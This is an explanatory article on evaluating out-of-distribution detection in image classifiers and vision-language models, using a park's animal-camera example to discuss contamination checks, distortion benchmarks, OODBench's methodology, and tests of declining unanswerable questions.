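A joint score is useful for choosing between complete systems. Li, Sha and colleagues compared two ways of training the same network. The first made it better at detecting handwritten digits, and the second at ranking its own mistakes on familiar pictures. The second got better joint scores, so it is the better choice if the test mixture resembles what the system will meet in use.

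But the same joint score can describe very different problems. Suppose two systems each process 900 photographs of listed animals and 100 of unlisted ones:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 800 | 800 |
| Wrong answers accepted on listed animals | 20 | 80 |
| Unlisted animals accepted | 80 | 20 |
| Listed animals rejected | 80 | 20 |

Both systems have a precision and recall of 800/900, giving an F1 of 0.89. System A needs a better way to reject unlisted animals, or labels for them. System B makes four times as many accepted mistakes on listed animals as System A, so its developers should look at the classifier and its training data. If the staff mislabelled 60 of those 80 photographs, though, the developers may have little to fix.

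An evaluator who wants to know the cause should therefore report the parts separately:

| Figure | What a poor result suggests |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on listed animals with the detector switched off | A weak classifier, hard photographs or wrong labels |
| AUROC for right against wrong answers on listed animals | Confidence that is a poor guide to the classifier's mistakes |
| AUROC for right answers against unlisted animals, with near and far animals separate | A detector that misses new categories |
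| Share of right answers rejected, with day, night and blurred photographs separate | A detector that reacts to harmless changes in appearance |

The park should also publish the four counts for each system at the threshold it will use, since an AUROC doesn't show how many wrong names will reach the people who count the animals. Before anyone can calculate any of these figures, somebody has to check which photographs show listed animals and whether their labels are right.

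## Models whose training data is unknown or nearly unlimited

Suppose the park replaces its ten-animal classifier with a vision-language model, a program that takes a picture and a written question and replies in text. Developers train such models on hundreds of millions or billions of captioned images from the web. The park can't confirm that the training data contained no bobcats, because many developers keep their data secret and nobody could look through all of it anyway. The model also has no fixed list of labels, so it can reply with any text, including "axolotl" or "none of these". Evaluators therefore can't identify held-out categories by checking the training data or a label list, and they have tried several substitutes.

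### Counting how often a concept appears

When the training data is public, evaluators can search it. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts from 27 standard tests appear in five public collections of captioned images. They did this in three steps:

1. Search the captions for the concept's name, treating "bobcats" and "bobcat" as the same word.
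2. Run an image-tagging program to find pictures that seem to show the concept.
3. Count the pairs that turn up in both searches.

They needed both searches because captions are unreliable. The picture and its caption shared no concept in 5% to 36% of pairs, depending on the collection.

Udandarao and colleagues then compared the counts with the accuracy of CLIP models, which label a picture by finding the phrase that fits it best. Accuracy rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of the count:

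accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(count)

If *b* is 10 points, going from 100 examples to 1,000 adds 10 points, but the next 10 points take another 9,000 examples. The trend persisted in a model trained on the 150 million images left after removing the 50 million most similar to the test images.

A high count shows that a supposedly unseen concept was in the training data, but a concept with a count of zero may still have been there if the tagging program missed it or the captions used another name. The trend comes from averaging over many concepts with similar counts, so it can't reliably predict accuracy on any one of them.

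Udandarao and colleagues also built a test called "Let It Wag!" from 290 of the rarest concepts. The 40 CLIP models they tried scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, though the gap was smaller for larger models. Rarity may not be the only reason for the gap. The test includes the tropical kingbird and the wormsnake, which are probably easy to confuse with related species however many pictures a model has seen.

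### Removing similar images and retraining

ImageNet-Sketch consists of drawings of ImageNet's categories. It is out of distribution for a network trained on photographs, but may not be for one trained on web images, which include many drawings. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found near-duplicates of 3.1% of these sketches in LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set.

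To find out how much such images help, they removed them and trained CLIP again. For each sketch, they measured its similarity to the closest picture in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every web image that was more similar to the sketch than that picture. For example, if the closest ImageNet picture to a sketch of a dog had a similarity of 0.6, they deleted every web image above 0.6. None of the remaining web images was closer to a sketch than the closest ImageNet picture was.

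This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images, and accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, should score about 14% on the sketches. Close matches therefore explain only about 5 of the 36 points separating CLIP from such a model.

But the deletions left many other drawings. In a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) trained a program to tell natural images from "renditions" such as drawings and paintings. They ran it on a training set from the earlier study, from which the researchers had removed close matches to six tests, and found that at least 6.4% of the remaining images, or 12 million, were renditions. When they trained CLIP on 57 million natural images alone, it did noticeably worse on renditions.

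The two results are compatible because CLIP needed drawings of some objects in its training data, but not close matches to the test sketches. An evaluator who calls a test "unseen" should therefore specify whether the pictures, the objects or the style are new.

The program that sorted images by style was right about 98% of the time when it called an image natural, so about a million of the 57 million may be something else. The larger problem is that this method requires the training data and enough computing power to retrain the model, and the park has neither for a commercial model.

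### New distortions

Another option is to make images so strange that they are unlikely to be on the web. The usual blurred, noisy and compressed test images no longer qualify, because web collections contain them. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) instead introduces six artificial distortions. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures, another covers it with stickers, and a third breaks it into bent vertical lines. The benchmark has more than 130,000 images in 16 broad categories, with five strengths of each distortion.

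Li, Klein and colleagues give three reasons to think that LAION-C images are less familiar than the older ones. First, they easily found web images that resemble the older distortions. Second, the FID, a distance between two sets of images based on a network's internal features, was about 70 between LAION-C and web images, compared with 40 for the older test. Third, models did worse on LAION-C. This reason is weak, because the designers had chosen distortions on which models did badly and adjusted the strongest level until either people or a standard network did no better than chance.

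Retraining gives better evidence. They took a large network trained on web images and trained it further on 336,000 images with the same distortions:

| Images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark squares | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The vertical lines lowered the network's score by 49 points, and training on them recovered 42, so most of that loss came from unfamiliarity. The stickers lowered it by 75 points, and training on them recovered 43. Some of the remaining loss is probably due to real difficulty, since stickers can hide the object. The network may also have learned shortcuts that only work on these distortions, so the second column doesn't show how well an ordinary model should do.

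Nineteen people also took the test. The best models roughly matched the best person on three distortions and clearly beat that person on the other three, so human accuracy is no longer an upper limit for this kind of test. LAION-C is public and may end up in training data, although its designers ask developers not to train on it.

### Images made after the training cutoff

A model can't have memorized a photograph taken after its developers stopped collecting data. *Seeking and Updating with Live Visual Knowledge* (2025) uses this fact to build a test from 28,488 images in news articles, videos and academic papers, dating from April 2024 to early May 2025. Such a test soon becomes outdated, because later models may have been trained on the images.

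*LiveK12Bench* (2026) therefore keeps adding new school examination papers. In one experiment, the researchers gave five models older and newer questions drawn in the same way. Every model did better on the older questions, by between 3.0 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 7.0 for the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B.

This could be because the models memorized some older questions, or because the newer papers are harder. An evaluator could check by adding a model whose training ended before either set came out. Suppose that model scores 60% on the older questions and 56% on the newer ones. It can't have memorized either set, so the 4-point gap reflects difficulty. If a recent model has a 7-point gap, memorization can explain only about 3 of those points.

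Statistical checks for memorization are less direct. *MMBench-Live* (2026) reports a check based on shifts in a model's confidence, which were much smaller for the paper's new images than for edited versions of old ones. The paper treats this only as a proxy, partly because developers disclose little about their training data.

Using a recent photo also doesn't make its subject new to the model. If the park tests the model on a deer photographed yesterday, the model can't have memorized that photo, but its training data probably includes many thousands of other deer.

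### OODBench

Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, tried to identify unfamiliar inputs without access to the training data. They started with four public collections of everyday and street scenes in which people had already labelled the objects. For each object in a picture, two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, scored how well the object's name fitted the picture. A model flagged the pair of picture and name in either of two cases:

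- the score was below 0.05
- another name on the list scored higher than the correct one

Pairs that both models flagged went into the "hard" OOD set, and pairs that only one model flagged went into the "simple" set. People then inspected a sample.

The final benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, 18,000 of them in the hard set. They come in pairs, such as "Does this image contain a bicycle?" and "Does this image not contain a bicycle?", so a model that always answers "yes" gets 50%. Lin and colleagues tested ten models. These are the results for five of them:

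| Model | In-distribution | Simple OOD | Hard OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.4% | 64.7% | 68.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.8% | 64.5% | 63.2% |

All ten models were 22 to 33 percentage points less accurate on the hard set than on the in-distribution questions. Much of the drop came from missed objects. GPT-4o recognised 96% of the objects present in the in-distribution questions but only 71% of those in the hard set.

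### Unfamiliar or just hard?

These results show that the selected questions are difficult, but not that the pictures are out of distribution. Suppose an evaluator takes 1,000 photographs from a model's own training population and picks the 100 that CLIP and BLIP-2 are worst at matching to their labels. Other models will probably do badly on those 100 as well, even though all the photographs are in distribution.

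The second rule makes this likely. As written, it lets at most one name per picture avoid being classed as OOD, because only one can have the highest score. In a street scene with a large bus and a small bicycle, "bus" would probably outrank "bicycle", so the bicycle counts as OOD. Lin and colleagues intend this, since they define an OOD object as one that is unimportant to the scene or has an unusual form. They reason that captions rarely mention such objects, so models learn little about them. But small bicycles are common in the background of street photographs.

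They offer several kinds of evidence that the selected pairs are unfamiliar, starting with the training data of 50 open models trained on COCO, one of the four collections. They applied their two rules to COCO's training pictures and checked whether any text about a picture mentioned the flagged object. For 49 of the models, they could be confident that the text mentioned the object in no more than 5% of the flagged pairs. This supports the idea that captions neglect such objects. But the models had trained on those pictures and on many others of the same objects, so neither the pictures nor the objects were new to them.

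For closed models such as GPT-4o, some researchers infer that the questions are OOD from the drop in accuracy, which is circular. Any sufficiently hard set of questions would lower accuracy, even one drawn from the training data.

The most relevant evidence is OODBench's comparison of its own data with images chosen for being hard. OODBench used an object detector to find COCO objects the detector was unsure about, then tested nine models on them. Only 206 of the 5,079 pairs in OODBench's hard COCO set were also in this collection, or about 4% (the paper misprints this as 0.0406%). The drop in accuracy varied more between models on the detector-selected images than on OODBench's, and models that did badly on one set often did relatively well on the other.

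That shows the two sets are different, but both could still be hard in different ways. A detector looks for individual objects, while CLIP and BLIP-2 judge how well a name fits a whole picture, so they are likely to do badly on different images. Five of the nine models scored lower on the detector's images, which Lin and colleagues consider in-distribution, than on the OOD ones. The size of a drop in score therefore doesn't show whether the images are OOD.

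If a model misses a bicycle in a street scene, an evaluator could crop the image around the bicycle and ask the question again. If the model now recognises it, the bicycle was probably too small or too easy to overlook. If the model still fails and people can name the object easily, an unfamiliar appearance becomes a more plausible explanation. Training the model on similar examples, as in the LAION-C experiment, would test that explanation directly.

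OODBench is still useful for testing whether models overlook secondary objects. A self-driving car has to detect a pedestrian at the edge of the image, so missing one is a model failure whether or not the image counts as OOD.

### Questions with no right answer

Some inputs have no valid answer even for a model that can use any word. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, test three such situations with multiple-choice questions. The park's versions might look like this:

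| Situation | Picture | Question and choices |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer is missing | A deer | Which animal is this? Bobcat, coyote or lynx |
| The choices don't fit the question | A deer | Which animal is this? Tuesday, seven or Paris |
| The question doesn't fit the picture | An empty clearing | What is the bobcat doing? Sleeping, eating or running |

The correct response to all three is to decline to answer. Unlike a classifier with a fixed list, a vision-language model can write "none of these". If the park wants that response and the model answers "lynx" instead, the model has failed, even though the input has no valid label. But if the instructions require the model to pick one of the choices, the test is at fault.

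The benchmark pairs each unanswerable question with an answerable version. According to *Dr. No* (2026), evaluators report accuracy on each kind and "dual accuracy", the share of pairs on which the model answers the answerable version correctly and declines the unanswerable one. A model that always declines gets 100% on the unanswerable questions but a dual accuracy of zero. If a model answers 80% of the answerable questions correctly and declines 60% of the unanswerable ones, its dual accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 60%, depending on how often it succeeds on both questions in a pair. Low dual accuracy can come from poor recognition or from reluctance to decline, so evaluators need all three figures.

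Unanswerable questions can also be too easy to spot. *TUBench* (2024) criticises earlier tests for using questions that had little to do with the picture. But its own table questions have a similar flaw, because the unanswerable ones were made by blanking out cells. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) reports that a simple program could identify these with over 99% accuracy from the image alone. A model might therefore do well just by declining whenever it sees a blank cell. To catch this, an evaluator could also ask about the filled cells in those same tables.

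### Results for newer models

Miyai and colleagues found that most models of early 2024, including GPT-4V, had trouble with unanswerable questions. These results shouldn't be used to judge current models, but tests from 2026 suggest that models still differ widely in how often they decline to answer. In *VB* (2026), a test of reasoning about what is visible in a picture, GPT-5 declined 78 of 300 items and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 14. GPT-5 had the lower overall score, at 0.625 compared with 0.727, so declining more often isn't necessarily a sign of better judgement. The older GPT-4o scored 0.728, so newer models don't necessarily do better.

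How the question is asked also matters. *From Knowing to Abstaining* distinguishes asking a model whether a question is answerable from testing whether it declines without a hint. The park's staff will just ask "Which animal is this?", so the second test is the relevant one. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) has a useful design for finding the point at which a model should decline. It tests eight models, including GPT-5.4, on clear, partly hidden and completely hidden views, and includes a version without pictures to check whether models can answer from the wording alone.

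Nobody outside the companies that build the latest models can count the concepts in a secret training set or retrain a model without those concepts, so it isn't known whether accuracy still follows the trend that Udandarao and colleagues found in CLIP. However, the gap between scores on old and new exam questions suggests that prior exposure still inflated some scores in 2026.

The park can avoid much of this uncertainty by using new photographs from its own cameras to test the exact version of the model it plans to use. It should include empty scenes and animals too hidden to identify, and pair each with a similar photograph that has a clear answer. The results will show how often the model reports a bobcat that isn't there, though not whether its training data included bobcats.
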